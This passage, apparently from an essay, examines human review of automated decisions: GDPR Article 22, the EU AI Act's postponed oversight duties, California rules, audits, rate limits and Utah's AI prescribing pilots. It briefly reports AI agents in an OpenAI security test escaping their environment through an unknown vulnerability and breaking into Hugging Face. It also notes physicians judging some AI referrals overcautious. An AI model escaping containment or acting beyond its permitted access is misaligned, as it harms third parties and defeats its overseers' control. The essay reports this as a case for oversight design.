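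Companies can also escape liability by splitting the work with a supplier, although the SCHUFA judgment made this harder for credit scores in Europe. Larger damages awards do little to deter a small company that cannot pay for the harm it causes.

### Required human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

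European data protection authorities say a company cannot escape the restriction on fully automated decisions by adding a token reviewer, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But an outsider can rarely tell how carefully someone reviewed a case.

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with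 the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. In the earlier example, the benefits agency's four reviewers, who have ten seconds per application, could have the right training and every control the law requires and still catch almost no errors.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before that date, postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, and AI built into products has until August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry. The regulation's preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The EU also weakened a duty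 that affects reviewers. Organizations used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Even when the Act applies in full, it may not cover some of the simplest algorithms. It treats systems that decide whether to grant or reclaim public benefits as high-risk, but its definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging would probably have fallen outside that definition. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, covers automated processing of personal data no matter how simple the method.

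The United States has no general equivalent of either law. California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions on matters such as loans, housing and jobs, and gave businesses until January 1, 2027, to comply. Businesses must tell people about the technology beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A business can avoid these duties by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This describes real review more precisely than the word "solely" does, but the regulator will still have to find out what reviewers do.

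Another California law allows only a physician or other qualified clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and requires them to consider the patient's own history first. Cigna's rapid denials show that a doctor's signature may be weak evidence that the doctor considered that history.

A regulator could measure how well people review an algorithm's decisions by slipping cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services already test their staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. The test would help identify companies that meet a legal duty to provide human review by employing people who never read the files. It would also show when even careful reviewers miss the errors.

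### The right to contest a decision

Appeals make an organization pay for its mistakes only when people use them. If one in 50 wrongly refused customers contests the decision and recovers the full loss, the warranty company's extra errors cost it 24 cents a claim. If half of them do, the errors cost it $6 a claim, more than the company saves by using the algorithm.

Actual appeal rates are often closer to one in 50, or lower, as the rarity of appeals against American health insurers suggests. Clear explanations may help. American lenders must give rejected applicants the specific reasons for a refusal, which at least gives them something to dispute. California's new rules let a business avoid offering an opt-out in some cases if people can appeal to a qualified reviewer who can overturn the decision.

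An organization can discourage appeals by making them slow, or by taking money first and leaving people to recover it. Changing what happens when nobody responds would probably help more than adding another appeal form. If a welfare agency had to prove a debt before collecting it, a recipient who was too ill or frightened to reply would not lose money by default.

### Testing, audits and incident reports

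Epic, an American maker of hospital software, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, it seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and flooded doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting a diagnosis a doctor had already made. A trial on new patients, before any doctor suspected sepsis, would have been much more likely to expose the problem.

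Testing corrects managers' beliefs about an algorithm, but it does not restrain a company that bears little of the harm. The warranty company already knows that its algorithm gets 10% of claims wrong. To change its decision, a regulator would have to set a standard for the algorithm to meet, such as an error rate no higher than the clerks'. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI before using it for high-impact decisions, monitor it afterward and give people a way to appeal. It also let agencies' chief AI officers waive these requirements, so an agency under pressure to save money can legally avoid them.

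Audits continue the testing once the system is in use, when the cases may differ from those tested earlier and the developer may have changed the software. An audit can cost little. In Michigan, a careful check of 20 randomly chosen cases would almost certainly have shown, within weeks of the launch, that most of the fraud findings the computer made on its own were wrong. Detecting a small difference in error rates takes thousands of cases, but the worst failures in public agencies have involved high error rates.

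Logs can show what a system did, but somebody has to read them in time. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After the attack was over, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, according to DeBardeleben. DeBardeleben recommends that the process proposing an action never be its only approver and auditor. Many companies already apply this principle to employees who handle their money.

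The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organizations using them to keep the logs for at least six months. Developers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These reports can warn other users of the same system, but a company that expects only a fine from reporting has a reason to define incidents narrowly. American aviation regulators address this problem by giving pilots some protection from penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional violations.

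### Limits on speed and scale

Suppose a faulty update makes the warranty algorithm refuse 1,000 valid claims a day. At $200 each, the harm is $200,000 a day until someone notices. If the software stops automatically after 100 more refusals than usual, the harm is about $20,000. This limit works even if no reviewer is paying attention, and it costs almost nothing on normal days. Stock exchanges rely on similar pauses, which have halted runaway trading but do not prevent the original mistake.

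Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar limits for AI, including automatic stops and access to only the data and tools a task requires. They also suggest making actions reversible where possible. An insurer could hold refusals for a day before sending them, or let an algorithm approve claims but not refuse them. Either rule would reduce the harm from an error without requiring anyone to read every file.

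Limits on speed can also relieve competitive pressure, as batch trading would on stock exchanges. But a company can get around a limit on one system by dividing the work among several, and managers may keep raising a limit that often interrupts business. Limits on access can also fail. OpenAI tried to contain its agents, but they got out through a vulnerability that nobody knew about.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

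In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. Human review will decrease in three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, physicians check decisions afterward, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

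The first two stages can reveal common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If 1% of the prescriptions were wrong, a perfect reviewer would have a 37% chance of finding no mistakes among the first 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance of finding none among the first 500. If a dangerous mistake happened once in 1,000 prescriptions, there would be about a 61% chance that it didn't appear among the first 500.

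The weekly sample then has to detect both rare mistakes and any decline in quality. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. They would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one mistake in the first week. But they would have had an 18% chance of seeing one without the update, so a single mistake would be weak evidence that quality had fallen, and they would need several weeks of results or a larger sample.

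Nolla's prices, which start at $4.99 a month, depend on this reduction in review. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and spends three minutes on each prescription, full review costs $7.50 per prescription, more than a patient's first monthly payment. Checking one prescription in 50 reduces the average to 15 cents. The state can easily enforce a schedule based on patient counts, but the schedule should also specify an error rate that would stop the next stage, so that review doesn't shrink if the early results are poor.

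Nolla remains partly exposed to liability under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The 12-month agreement relaxes some rules for the company but still lets people who suffer physical harm seek remedies under any law it does not waive. That clause gives no such assurance to patients who lose only money, for example by buying the wrong cream. The agreement also states that Utah does not endorse Nolla's use of AI.

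In the first phase of Utah's earlier pilot for prescription renewals, physicians were still reviewing every AI recommendation, although early coverage described the pilot as working without doctors, TechTarget reports. They were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterward, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

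The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of those recommendations, according to Human Progress. Requiring only one physician to agree is a lenient standard. If the physicians judged independently, each could have rejected about 17% of the renewals and the figure would still be 97%. The real rejection rate was probably lower, because doctors usually agree on easy cases. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small. The state has started an independent review, which should be more informative.

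In April, Bressman called Utah's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) and noted that similar pilots were set to follow. By October, Utah had added three, for acne, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

### When review costs more than it prevents

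Requiring a person to review every decision can do more harm than good. Suppose the acne AI makes one mistake in 100 prescriptions, and a $7.50 review catches 80% of them. The state would be requiring Nolla to spend about $940 for each mistake caught. That is poor value if a mistake usually causes mild irritation, but worthwhile if it would have put someone in the hospital.

Review can also harm the people it is meant to protect. A patient who waits two weeks for a doctor to approve a routine renewal may run out of medication. In the renewal pilot, the AI referred 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. About 9% of all patients therefore waited for a review that the doctor thought unnecessary, though caution is sensible in a new system. Reviewers may also replace good decisions with worse ones, as most of the bail judges did when they overrode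 their algorithm.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if every AI decision requires approval, usually either reviewers rubber-stamp the decisions or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer audits and monitoring, with people stepping in when something unusual happens. A rule that binds all competitors can keep a less safe one from winning, but it doesn't prevent rubber-stamping, because even a company with no rivals saves money by hurrying its reviewers.

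A company's accounts are a bad guide to whether review is worthwhile, because they leave out harm to other people. A regulator should count all the harm, including what patients or claimants lose through delay.

Careful review of a sample is often a reasonable compromise. At the benefits agency, 63 people would be needed to spend three minutes on each of the day's 10,000 applications, but seven could review a random tenth of them. If those seven caught every error in their sample, they would find about 50 of the day's 500 mistakes and measure the software's error rate precisely enough for managers to notice when it rose. The other 450 or so mistakes would still take effect. That may be tolerable when the agency can find the people affected and repay them, but not when the decision leaves someone without food or medicine in the meantime.
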